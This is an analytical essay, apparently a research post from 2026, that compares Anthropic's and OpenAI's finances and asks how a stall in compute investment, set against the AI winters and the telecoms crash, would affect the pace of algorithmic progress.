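Anthropic's figures are more reliable than OpenAI's because it had to publish them in a prospectus, which US companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission before an IPO. Quarterly figures in a prospectus are normally unaudited, but the company is legally liable for them. OpenAI is still private, and most public information about its finances comes from journalists who cite investor presentations or unnamed people.

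The table below draws on The Tech Portal and *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) for Anthropic. For OpenAI, it draws on *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (PYMNTS, 2026), *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'* (Dina, 2026), and *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026), a Korean account of a Wall Street Journal report.

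| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth over the previous quarter | 47% | about 50% |
| Operating loss, third quarter | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion, or $13.5 billion counting stock-based pay |
| Cash and similar assets, end of September | $132 billion | more than $100 billion |
| Spending commitments, mostly for compute | $895 billion | about $750 billion by the end of the decade |
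| Basis | company filing, quarterly figures normally unaudited | press reports, largely from unnamed sources |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue figures are not fully comparable. Anthropic counts all sales made through cloud companies as its own revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some of them, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). The difference matters because nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, 2026).

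Anthropic had a net loss of $104 billion for the nine months, but Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* attributes $94 billion of it to an accounting adjustment. Anthropic had borrowed money through notes that lenders could exchange for shares, and the notes rose in value as the company did. The company's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used over the same nine months, according to the Israeli news site ynet's *האוויר יצא מהבועה* (2026).

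OpenAI is much further from covering its spending with revenue. It expects to spend $45 billion more cash than it takes in during 2026, a shortfall about 80% larger than it had forecast, and expects another $40 billion shortfall in 2027. If it takes in $35 billion in 2026 and the shortfall is as expected, revenue will cover only about 44% of its $80 billion in spending.

OpenAI also gives investors a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Its run rate of about $50 billion in September was well above the $35 billion in revenue it expects for all of 2026, because revenue had been much lower at the start of the year. A run rate describes a growing company's current size better than a year's booked revenue, but it assumes that revenue will stay at the latest month's level.

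### What happened when OpenAI's revenue stopped growing

OpenAI ended November with a revenue run rate of $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). One of the Journal's sources said this was about 20% below OpenAI's internal forecast for the quarter. The sources blamed a weak launch of GPT-6.2, the company's newest model. Neither individuals nor businesses had raised their spending as much as OpenAI expected.

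This is a small test of how a stall might affect revenue. Revenue stayed level, and customers did not leave in large numbers, at least within two months. But the model had not stalled. GPT-6.2 Astra had one of the two highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index in November, so better benchmark results evidently do not guarantee more sales. OpenAI's dissatisfied customers could also turn to Anthropic, a strong competitor. If every company's models stopped improving at once, customers would have less reason to switch to another leading model, though they might still switch to a cheaper one.

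OpenAI's plans would be in serious trouble if its revenue stopped growing. It forecasts $105 billion of revenue and $40 billion of cash burn in 2027, which implies spending of about $145 billion. If revenue stayed at $50 billion and OpenAI spent as planned, it would burn $95 billion and use up most or all of its cash in about a year. It would spend less than planned, because serving fewer customers takes fewer chips, and it would have time to cut other costs, though these include research and training.

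Anthropic could keep up its spending for longer. If its revenue stayed at the third-quarter level of $68 billion a year from October 2026 to the end of 2030, it would take in about $288 billion. According to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*, about $447 billion of its commitments fall in that period. If its other cash costs stayed near $18 billion a year, it would be short by about $237 billion. That is almost exactly what it has: $132 billion at the end of September, $79 billion from the IPO and $26 billion from the private sale.

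The two numbers match by coincidence, and the estimate is rough. It leaves no room for compute beyond the existing contracts, for lower prices, or for the other half of the commitments, which fall after 2030. But it shows that money raised in good times can carry a company through several years of flat revenue. Research could then continue for some time on money already raised, even if investors later lost confidence in the company.

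Anthropic risks losing customers much faster than it can reduce its costs. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that 80% of the company's revenue in the first half of the year depended on how much customers used its models, and that many of those customers had made no long-term commitment. Anthropic's infrastructure contracts can require it to pay for years, even for capacity it does not use. One equipment lease will cost $125 billion over five years.

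### Whether businesses get enough for their money

The number of customers paying Anthropic at least $100,000 a year grew from about 950 to 11,900 in the year to September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Existing customers also spent about nine times as much as a year before. More than half of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, are already among these customers, so further growth in that group will have to come mostly from heavier use, which still has plenty of room to increase. OpenAI has 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom only about 100 million pay. It has begun showing advertisements to the rest, and its advertising run rate has reached $3 billion. This income depends on how many people use ChatGPT, so it may hold up well even if OpenAI's models improve only slowly.

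Customers may pay for AI without gaining from it. The AI100 panel found no visible effect on companies' returns, and a business that is still experimenting may stop paying if the experiment fails. The risk is greater when a few customers provide much of the revenue, and Anthropic's top five accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

Dylan Patel, founder of the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, thinks customers gain far more from AI models than they pay for them. In an interview titled *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, he cites Jane Street, a trading firm that can turn better analysis into profits, and Meta, which can use the models to improve its advertising. If he is right, those two would have good reason to keep buying even if progress stalled. But he offers no measurements, and few businesses can turn a slightly better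 answer into money as directly as a trading firm can.

### Margins after a stall

Patel also estimates that the compute for serving customers costs about $10 million to $15 million a year for each megawatt of power the chips draw, and that Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million per megawatt. At those rates, each dollar spent on serving customers brings in three to five dollars, and the company can spend the difference on training.

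SemiAnalysis sells research on chips and data centers, so Patel has a business interest in strong demand for both. He also has access to more industry data than most commentators. In the same interview he said OpenAI might become profitable in the third quarter, but it lost $10.9 billion that quarter.

Anthropic's own accounts show a lower ratio, with about $1.70 earned in the third quarter for each dollar spent on compute of all kinds. Both figures can be right, because Patel's covers only the chips that serve customers, at their most profitable. If a third to a half of Anthropic's compute earned money at Patel's rate and the rest went to training and research, the average would be about $1.70.

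A company in this position could easily survive a stall by cutting most of its training and relying on revenue from its existing models. It would make large profits, but they would no longer fund better models.

The profits might not last, either. Anthropic can charge several times its costs because few others offer anything as good. Patel points out that anyone can download an open model, such as Kimi from the Chinese company Moonshot, run it on rented chips and earn more than the chips cost. These cheaper models remain behind while the leading models keep improving, but they would have time to catch up if progress stalled. Patel expects something similar even without a technical limit if companies hold back their best models for safety reasons, since their older models would have to compete with rivals that had caught up.

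A price cut reduces profits by a larger percentage than revenue. Suppose a megawatt costs a company $12.5 million and brings in $50 million, which leaves $37.5 million for training and other purposes. If competition halves the price the company can charge and the same chips do the same amount of work, it has $12.5 million left, a third as much. At a quarter of the old price, it has nothing left. Lower prices would attract more use, but serving that use would take more chips.

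AI prices already show some signs of pressure. Lower prices on new models and contractual discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million between the second and third quarters, or 3.5% of its third-quarter revenue. In October, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra at half the price of two of its other models. The image-sharing company Pinterest told investors that open models trained on its own data had cut the cost of some tasks by more than 92% compared with closed ones, ynet reports. A company that knows exactly which tasks it needs AI for, as Pinterest does, has less need for the best general model.

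So far, the cost of compute has hurt Anthropic more than competition has. Its adjusted operating margin, which leaves out stock-based pay and some donations, fell from 19% to 15% in the third quarter, largely because the company had to rent extra capacity at short notice. This problem might ease if progress stalled, because companies would need fewer new chips and rental prices would drop. But Anthropic would save only on compute it had not already contracted for at today's prices.

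### How fast spending would have to rise

Revenue would have to grow, not just last, for compute to keep growing at its recent rate. If training compute grows 5x a year and a dollar buys 1.4x as much compute each year, spending has to grow about 3.6x a year (5 ÷ 1.4).

Anthropic has to pay $69.8 billion on its commitments in the 12 months from October 2026, so about $70 billion is a reasonable starting point for one leading company's annual spending. If that spending grew 3.6x a year, it would pass $1.2 trillion, roughly 1% of annual world output, in a little over two years.

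The 5x growth rate is the weaker assumption because it describes single training runs, which companies can enlarge without buying more chips. The table therefore also includes the slower growth rates of OpenAI's and Anthropic's total compute (3x to 4x) and of the supply of new AI chips (2.5x).

| Compute grows by | A dollar buys | Spending must grow by | Time from $70 billion to 1% of world output |
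|---|---|---|---|
| 5x a year | 1.4x more each year | 3.6x a year | 2.2 years |
| 4x a year | 1.4x more each year | 2.9x a year | 2.7 years |
| 3x a year | 1.5x more each year | 2x a year | 4.1 years |
| 2.5x a year | 1.5x more each year | 1.7x a year | 5.6 years |

AI spending could rise above one percent of world output. The industry is already close to that level, since Patel estimates capital expenditure on AI (mainly data centers and chips) at a little over $1 trillion in 2026. But if that total grew 3.6x a year, it would pass a tenth of world output in two years. Patel, who is among the most optimistic about demand, expects about $2 trillion in 2027. Doubling spending would let compute grow nearly 3x.

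He also accepts that AI companies' own income cannot pay for this investment yet. He expects OpenAI and Anthropic to earn hundreds of billions of dollars in 2027, while the industry invests $2 trillion. The gap is less severe than it looks, because data centers earn money for several years and much of the compute serves other businesses. But in the meantime, the large cloud companies and their lenders have to provide most of the money.

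For years these companies paid for data centers out of profits from advertising, shopping and software, but now even they need outside money. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) reports that Meta wants to raise up to $95 billion by selling new shares, more than it has ever raised this way. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has agreed with the investment firm Apollo to lease $40 billion worth of AI chips and servers. Investors grew uneasy in October about how much of the boom depended on debt, while rising interest rates made that debt more expensive. Anthropic has warned that it may not receive all the compute it has contracted for if its partners cannot borrow enough to buy the chips.

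Existing revenue could probably support Anthropic's current level of research, but somewhat less than half of OpenAI's current spending. Almost no plausible amount of revenue from today's models could support spending that doubles or triples every year, so a stall would first affect the growth of spending.

### The AI winters of the 1970s and 1980s

In each of its two winters, AI lost much of its funding after failing to meet expectations.

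In the first downturn, governments withdrew funding. The United States had spent about $20 million on machine translation when an expert committee concluded in 1966 that human translators were faster, better and cheaper. Most federal support for the field then ended. In Britain, the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical report for the Science Research Council in 1973, and the council then stopped funding AI at all but a few universities. The US defense research agency, now called DARPA, also canceled a speech recognition program worth about $3 million a year. AI had no single budget, so we can only trace the cuts program by program, but they were nearly total in machine translation and at most British universities.

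Research slowed but did not stop. Programmers in France developed the language Prolog in the early 1970s, and a group at Stanford built MYCIN, which recommended treatment for blood infections about as well as specialists did. Programs like MYCIN, known as expert systems, became the basis of the next boom.

This AI winter has little in common with the present. The field sold almost nothing, so it had little revenue to replace its funding when a few officials lost confidence. The funding was also tiny by today's standards. But the episode does support one of the pessimists' points, that funders who pay for expected results can leave within a year or two of being disappointed.

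By the mid-1980s companies were buying AI expert systems and Lisp machines, which were computers designed to run AI programs. In 1987 the market for Lisp machines, worth about half a billion dollars a year, collapsed almost completely, mainly because ordinary workstations could now run the same programs for much less money. Expert systems also turned out to be expensive to maintain, since experts had to keep rewriting their rules by hand. DARPA's new managers cut AI funding sharply at about the same time.

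The sellers of Lisp machines lost their revenue because a cheaper product caught up. OpenAI and Anthropic face a similar threat from open models. But AI models now have hundreds of millions of users and do many kinds of work, while the expert systems that ran on Lisp machines each did one narrow job.

Technical progress in this period came largely from people outside the boom. In 1986 Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams popularized backpropagation, the method that still trains nearly all neural networks. Three years later Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs used it to train a convolutional network to read handwritten postal codes. AlexNet, in 2012, was a much larger convolutional network. One of the most important ideas in modern AI dates from the beginning of an AI winter, but researchers needed more than 20 years and far cheaper compute to show what it could do.

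The pace of AI progress before 2010 already includes the effects of both AI winters. Training compute seems to have grown in that period mostly because chips improved, and the computer industry developed those chips for other customers. A new funding crash would therefore not by itself push progress below the pre-2010 pace. It might if AI companies have become such important customers for advanced chips that chip development slowed too.

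### The telecoms crash

The telecoms crash that began in 2001 is closer in scale to current AI investment. In the late 1990s, telephone and network companies borrowed heavily to lay optical fiber, encouraged by claims that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko found that it was doubling about once a year, which was still extremely fast but not nearly enough to fill the new cables. Prices for capacity collapsed, and Global Crossing and WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002. WorldCom's managers had also falsified its accounts. US telecoms companies cut their capital expenditure by roughly half between 2000 and 2003.

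Equipment makers suffered even more. Some had lent customers the money to buy equipment, so they lost both sales and loans. Nortel, one of the largest makers of optical equipment, laid off about two-thirds of its staff. The next generation of optical equipment, which sent data four times as fast over each channel, came into wide use years later than the industry had planned.

People who used the internet barely noticed the crash. Traffic kept growing quickly because the fiber was already in the ground and new owners could buy it cheaply. Video sites and cloud services later used the spare capacity to grow. People kept finding new ways to use the technology after the crash, even though the equipment improved more slowly.

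The same thing could happen with AI. Companies are again borrowing to build ahead of demand, and suppliers are again financing their customers. AMD, Broadcom and Nvidia, which sell AI chips, and TSMC, which makes them, took part in Anthropic's private share sale in November. If funding ran out, other companies could buy the data centers cheaply and use them to serve existing models.

Before the telecoms crash, companies had laid far more fiber than anyone was using, whereas AI companies still cannot get enough chips, so a crash caused purely by overbuilding is less likely for now. If one came, the surplus chips would be less useful than the spare fiber was, because fiber lasts for decades and AI chips become outdated within several years. Researchers would have a few years of cheap compute and then depend on whatever new chips the industry could still afford to make.

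### How investors reacted to calls for a slower pace

In September 2026, investors also had to consider that AI companies might slow progress deliberately. On Saturday, September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to develop its most capable models more slowly for safety reasons. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him. When the markets opened on Monday, investors sold shares in the companies that supply AI's infrastructure.

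According to The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry's biggest names sound the alarm* (2026), the main index of chip stocks fell 6% in early trading. Lam Research and Applied Materials, which make equipment for chip factories, lost 8% and 7%. Losses were smaller by the end of the day, when Nvidia closed down 3.3%, AMD 4%, and a fund tracking the technology-heavy Nasdaq index only 0.5%, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026).

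Companies that sell software and cloud services did better. Tiarsmith (2026), in *Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft Rise While Nvidia Falls*, describes a shift of money from chips to software that morning, although The Straits Times reported that Meta fell by more than 1.4%. This pattern fits the distinction between the two sources of money, since slower progress would hurt companies that sell equipment for future models more than companies that earn money from current ones.

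Some analysts told the L.A. Times in *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026) that existing models could keep serving customers during a pause. One of them, Joel Brookhart of Patel's firm SemiAnalysis, did not expect growth to slow much. Max Kettner of HSBC argued in Business Standard's *Global markets fall sharply as AI slowdown worries hit chipmakers* (2026) that slower building could eventually make AI companies more profitable. Ipek Ozkardeskaya of Swissquote was more worried, and asked in The Straits Times who would pay for the leases, debt and power contracts if demand for compute grew more slowly than expected.

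The reaction is weak evidence of how much investors depend on progress. Other news also moved prices that day. Oil had risen above $108 a barrel, and Mint's *US market crash* notes that investors expected the US central bank to raise interest rates that week. SoftBank, a large shareholder in OpenAI, fell 11%, but Altman had also just ruled out an OpenAI IPO in 2026. Above all, many investors may have doubted that a slowdown would happen, so a small fall in price doesn't show whether one would do little harm or great harm. If a slowdown would reduce Nvidia's value by a third, for example, a 3.3% fall would mean that investors thought it only 10 percentage points more likely than before.

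Anthropic still raised $81 billion two months after the essay, in the largest IPO on record, selling its shares at $83, above the range it had originally proposed. In *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026), Stan reports that the shares rose on the first day even though US stock indexes were at seven-month lows. That day, Amodei repeated his promise that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to make sure its models were safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. In *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race*, Hsiao (2026) suggests that a coordinated slowdown could even relieve AI companies of some of their costs, but finds no public evidence that this was the reason for the calls for a slowdown.

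OpenAI had a harder time raising money. It cut its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and its target valuation from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. In early December it was still trying to close the round, and Dina reports that it had given investors more time. Both companies had leading models, but Anthropic had higher revenue and much smaller losses. Investors evidently considered current income as well as future models.

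Even so, the price investors paid for Anthropic makes sense only if the company keeps growing. At $1.5 trillion, it was worth about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. If revenue stopped growing, Anthropic kept a fifth of it as profit, and investors valued the company at 20 times that profit, a fairly ordinary price for a mature business, it would be worth about $270 billion, less than a fifth of its price at the IPO. The rest of that price depends on future growth. Some of that growth could come from businesses making better use of today's models, which would let investors keep much of their money in AI even if model progress stalled.

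## Whether better algorithms depend on more compute

If investment levels off, compute will grow only as fast as chips improve, and most further progress will have to come from better methods. Methods have improved quickly for more than a decade, but researchers also had much more compute every year. Slower compute growth could hold methods back because researchers would run fewer experiments than they otherwise could and would gain less from methods that help mainly in very large training runs.

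### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute a model needs each year to reach a fixed level of performance. Anson Ho and colleagues did this in 2024 with 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they found that the compute needed in pretraining halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is an efficiency gain of 2.7x a year, which other writers usually round to 3x, with an interval of 1.8x to 6.3x. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a similar range of roughly 2x to 6x.

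*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares this result with two others that seem to agree. Dario Amodei guessed in 2025 that methods improve about 4x a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates 3.2x a year from the prices companies charge to run open models of a fixed ability, after subtracting the effect of cheaper hardware. Without such adjustments, prices for a fixed ability fall 9x to 900x a year, partly because companies spend extra compute on training to make a model cheaper to run.

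Estimates based on benchmark scores are higher and vary more. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues tried several methods. One of them, simply looking for newer models that matched older ones with less compute, gave estimates from 2x to 400x a year, and they consider it quite unreliable. Ho's review of the evidence in Epoch AI's newsletter also lists an estimate by Aaron Scher.

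| Estimate | Yearly gain | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3x | 1.5x to 64x, with updated data |
| Prices of open models | 3.2x | 1.5x to 6.8x |
| Whitfill and colleagues, from time horizons | 3.5x | 1.9x to 37x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | 6x | 2x to 50x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, direct comparison | 10x | 2x to 400x |
| Scher, 2025 | 20x | 2x to 200x |
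| Ho's current best guess | 10x | 2x to 50x |

The ranges are wide mainly because companies rarely publish how much compute they used. With so few models to compare, a single pair can produce an absurd result. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. Treating that pair as a trend would imply that methods improve fivefold every month, or more than 200 million-fold a year.

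Statistical models use more of the data but depend on their assumptions. The 2024 study assumed that all companies had equally good methods at any given time, which Ho now calls clearly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this could cut the estimated growth rate to as little as a ninth. But all the estimates miss much of the progress in post-training, which is everything developers do to a model after pretraining, including reasoning training. Ho and a co-author estimated that reasoning training improved the first reasoning models on some benchmarks as much as ten times more pretraining compute would have. Ho's best guess of 10x a year is higher than the older figures partly because it includes post-training.

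The faster methods improve, the less a scaling limit would slow progress. If methods improve 3x a year, slowing the growth of training compute from 5x to 1.5x a year cuts the growth of effective compute by 44%. If they improve 10x a year, the cut is 31%. Neither figure applies if the improvement in methods depends on compute.

### Better data and borrowed compute

Ho is suspicious of the higher estimates. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024, came out almost six years after OpenAI's GPT-2. If methods had become 10x more efficient each year, the total gain over that period would have been about a million times, yet the two models are built in much the same way.

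Better training data may explain part of the difference. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that what people call algorithmic progress has come mostly from better data. Developers now filter web text heavily and add text written by other models. Millidge also saw signs in 2025 that algorithms themselves were starting to contribute more, through larger changes to network design and a new way of adjusting parameters during training.

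Some of these savings depend on uncounted compute. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of its training compute, but that 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation therefore helps small models catch up with larger ones, but does much less to improve the best models once those stop growing.

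In September 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author, Han, tested the effects of data and algorithms separately in *pretraining progress is mostly data*. They trained small models on many combinations of published model designs and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. On ten fairly easy benchmarks, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data improved results as much as using 12 times more compute, while switching designs was equivalent to using 3.7 times more.

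Their estimate for both changes together was only 1.57x a year, or about 15x over the six years. That is roughly a third of what multiplying 12 by 3.7 would give. It is also much less than Ho's 3x a year, a gap they attribute partly to the small size of their models. They think the main achievement of model research was making very large training runs possible, by keeping them from becoming unstable or running out of memory. Experiments on small models can't measure that benefit.

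It is unclear whether better data can replace compute growth. Better filtering draws on a finite stock of text, and it may help large models less, since they can learn from poor text with little loss. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 essay from Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI, cites a paper in which filtering helped less as compute grew, until it was best not to filter. Still, Ho notes that models improved over a recent year in which training compute grew little, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation.

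### A model in which algorithms follow compute

Whitfill and colleagues worked out what happens if experimental compute is the only thing that limits research. They write Y for the time horizon, C for training compute and A for the quality of the methods, so that A × C is effective compute. They assume that the horizon depends on effective compute in some smooth way:

Y = F(A × C)

In growth rates, this is the sum introduced at the beginning, with responsiveness measuring how strongly horizons react to effective compute:

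growth of Y = responsiveness × (growth of C + growth of A)

They then add an equation that economists use for the production of ideas, with E for experimental compute:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is the speed at which methods improve. λ (lambda) measures how much additional experiments help, and β, as in the AI Futures model, how much harder new ideas become to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of methods:

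growth of A ∝ E^λ ÷ A^β

Suppose experimental compute grows at a steady rate. If methods improve faster than the experiments can support, A^β outgrows E^λ and progress slows down. If they improve more slowly than that, progress speeds up. It settles at the rate where both grow equally fast:

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

If training compute and experimental compute also grow at the same rate, the whole model reduces to one line:

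growth of Y = responsiveness × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Horizon growth is therefore proportional to compute growth as long as responsiveness stays the same. Whitfill and colleagues infer that it did between 2019 and 2025, because horizons and OpenAI's compute both grew at steady rates. In their model, that could not happen if responsiveness were changing. With responsiveness constant, halving compute growth halves progress in the model, because methods slow down along with compute instead of making up for it.

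### How well the evidence supports the model

Whitfill and colleagues used Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 to test whether responsiveness is constant. They fitted lines with the same slope to 30 data points from the two families. Compute explained 90.6% of the variation in horizons within each set of points, or 94.9% after they adjusted for the ratio of training text to model size. They inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks. They also measured Llama's horizons directly, but less carefully than METR normally does.

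The fit is good, but it supports only half of the argument. The methods stay the same within a family, so the test can't show whether better methods depend on experimental compute. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that other models with constant responsiveness would fit equally well.

Under OpenAI's plans, compute growth slows after about 2028, and the model predicts that AI will reach a 50% success rate on one-month tasks in 2033, compared with 2029 at the old pace. AI would reach an 80% success rate on those tasks seven years later than on the old trend. The delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the progress toward them would happen after the slowdown. A curve that lets responsiveness decline at high compute fits the data slightly better, and it predicts a delay of seven years instead of two even for one-week tasks.

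The speed-up since 2024 is a serious problem for the model. The forecast assumes that horizons double about every seven months, but METR has since measured a doubling time of 89 days, while OpenAI's compute kept growing at about its old rate. If responsiveness were still at the level measured on Llama and Qwen, methods would have to improve more than 100x a year to explain the faster doubling. That is implausible, so either responsiveness has probably risen or the model leaves out something important, such as reasoning training. Both forecast dates also now look late, because horizons need fewer than four doublings to go from 16 hours to a working month of about 170 hours.

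The model also assumes that progress can't speed up without more compute, which rules out gains such as AI systems making human researchers more productive. It can therefore show how much a compute limit would slow progress if experiments were the only constraint, but it can't show whether experiments are the only constraint.

### Progress after a limit if researchers also matter

In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues let methods depend on research staff as well as experiments. They take estimates for OpenAI that give staff a weight of 0.67 and experimental compute a weight of 0.33, with λ/β at 0.95. Responsiveness is 0.454. Putting these numbers together gives:

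growth of Y = 0.454 × (1.31 × growth of compute + 0.64 × growth of staff)

Growth rates here are natural logarithms, so 4x a year is 1.39 and 1.6x is 0.47. If compute grows 4x a year and staff 1.6x, which was roughly OpenAI's pace, horizons grow at a rate of 0.96 a year and double every 8.6 months.

The table applies the same formula to slower growth. The calculations are a rough illustration and do not come from Whitfill and colleagues.

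| Compute grows | Staff grows | Horizons double every |
|---|---|---|
| 4x a year | 1.6x a year | 8.6 months |
| 1.4x a year | 1.6x a year | 2.1 years |
| 1.4x a year | 1.18x a year | 2.8 years |
| 1.4x a year | not at all | 3.5 years |
| 1.5x a year, as before 2010 | not at all | 2.8 years |

If spending on compute stopped rising but companies kept hiring at the same pace, progress would slow to about a third of its former speed. If hiring stopped too, progress would slow to about a fifth.

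The last row converts the pre-2010 growth of compute into the same units, since nobody measured time horizons then. To match that row with compute growing 1.4x a year, research staff would have to grow about 18% a year. That looks achievable, since *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* puts staff growth across the industry at about 23%. The growth actually required is somewhat higher, because the field was presumably growing before 2010 too. But to match the first row, staff would have to grow about 14-fold every year, which is impossible with human researchers.

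The formula may understate what methods contribute. With compute growing 4x a year and staff 1.6x, it implies that methods improve only 2.1x a year, while Whitfill and colleagues get 3.5x from the horizons themselves. The doubling times are also long-run values, and progress would take time to slow to them.

### What happens if nothing grows

Commercial value, talent and tools could also remain at their present level without growing any further. The model shows how quickly progress would then slow. If experimental compute and staff stay constant, only A changes in the equation for methods, and its growth rate falls over time:

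g(t) = g₀ ÷ (1 + β × g₀ × t)

Here g₀ is the growth rate when the inputs stop growing, and t is the number of years since then. If methods are improving 3.5x a year at that point, g₀ is 1.25. If doubling the research effort also doubles the speed of progress, λ is 1 and β is about 1.05. The rate of improvement then falls to 1.7x a year after one year and about 1.2x a year after five. Over those five years, methods become about 7 times more efficient, compared with about 500 times at the old pace.

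The rate of progress never reaches zero, but it eventually falls below any fixed baseline. It falls more slowly if additional researchers and experiments partly duplicate each other. With λ at one half and λ/β unchanged, methods are still improving by about 1.3x a year after five years.

Even on a fixed budget, experimental compute would grow somewhat because chips would keep improving. If it grew 1.4x a year, the gain from better methods would eventually settle at about 1.1x a year with a constant staff, or 1.5x if staff kept growing 1.6x a year.

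All these results require β to be greater than zero, meaning that ideas become harder to find. Few researchers doubt this, but the estimates behind the 0.95 come from a single company over a few years. Because compute, staff and methods all grew together in that period, their effects are hard to separate.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Compute may matter even for methods that researchers have already found. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the progress measured in Ho's 2024 study, which implied a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency from 2012 to 2023.

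They began with a small transformer and replaced its modern components with older ones, such as earlier methods of encoding each word's position in a sentence. Then they measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the modern components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. Their effects also overlapped. Multiplying the individual reductions from all the changes since the LSTM, the type of network that transformers replaced, gives a factor of 21.7, but the actual combined reduction was a factor of 7.9.

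That left most of the 22,000 unexplained, so Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers in a range of sizes, up to about 29 million parameters. The transformers improved faster as compute grew. By their fitted curves, an LSTM needs about 31,000 times more compute to halve its avoidable error, while a modern transformer needs about 1,700 times more. The transformer's advantage therefore increases with the size of the training run. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. A transformer with older components improved with scale almost as fast as the modern one, so the newer components helped by about the same factor at every size.

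Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the training budget that the trend among notable models implies for 2023, gives these gains:

| Source of the gain | Estimated saving in compute |
|---|---|
| Replacing LSTMs with early transformers | 352x |
| Dividing compute better between model size and training text | 3.7x |
| Improvements that help about equally at every scale | 2.6x |
| Total | about 3,360x |

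In 2022, DeepMind researchers corrected how developers divided compute between model size and training text, after finding that models had been too large for the amount of text they were trained on. This mistake also did more harm as compute grew. Measured in doublings, 88% of the total gain came from the two changes whose benefit depends on scale.

If this is right, people who multiply compute growth by algorithmic progress have counted some gains twice. The transformer dates from 2017, but its measured advantage over the LSTM kept increasing because companies kept training larger models. Once training runs stop growing, that advantage stops increasing. Improvements that help at every scale contributed only 2.6x in 11 years, or about 9% a year.

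To illustrate the problem, Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger models that all use the same recent design. The series appears to become 63% more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM, but its efficiency does not improve when compared with an ordinary transformer. Continued progress relative to an LSTM would therefore be no reason to expect any improvement over today's methods.

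The extrapolation is the weakest part of the study. The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, while the 2023 estimate is for runs about 100,000 times larger. If the difference in slope between LSTMs and transformers is 25% smaller or larger than measured, the total gain could be anywhere from 485x to 35,860x. Even then, the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain. Gundlach and colleagues also did not test better data or reasoning training, and other settings might have made LSTMs scale better.

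Forethought estimated the effect of compute growth using an earlier version of the study, which reported larger total gains. If training runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP from 2017 on, it estimated, algorithmic efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7. Nearly all of the gain at that fixed scale would still have come from the transformer. Two other studies suggest that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each word, also gain more from their design at larger scale. Reasoning training probably benefits from scale too, since a model that never solves a problem has no successes to learn from.

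Forethought leaves open the possibility that methods will keep improving. If some methods work only at large scale, today's training runs may have made many new ones worth trying, and researchers could continue exploring them after compute stopped growing. In 2022, one of phdead's readers described a similar overhang of unexplored ideas. The history of small models is little help in estimating how many such ideas there are.

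### Important ideas that needed little compute

A limit on compute would quickly stop research if new methods required ever larger experiments. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, checked whether they do by listing 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimating how much compute the original papers needed. About half would have been possible with no more compute than GPT-2's training used, or on eight H100 chips. A quarter needed almost no compute because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. The transformer paper used eight chips.

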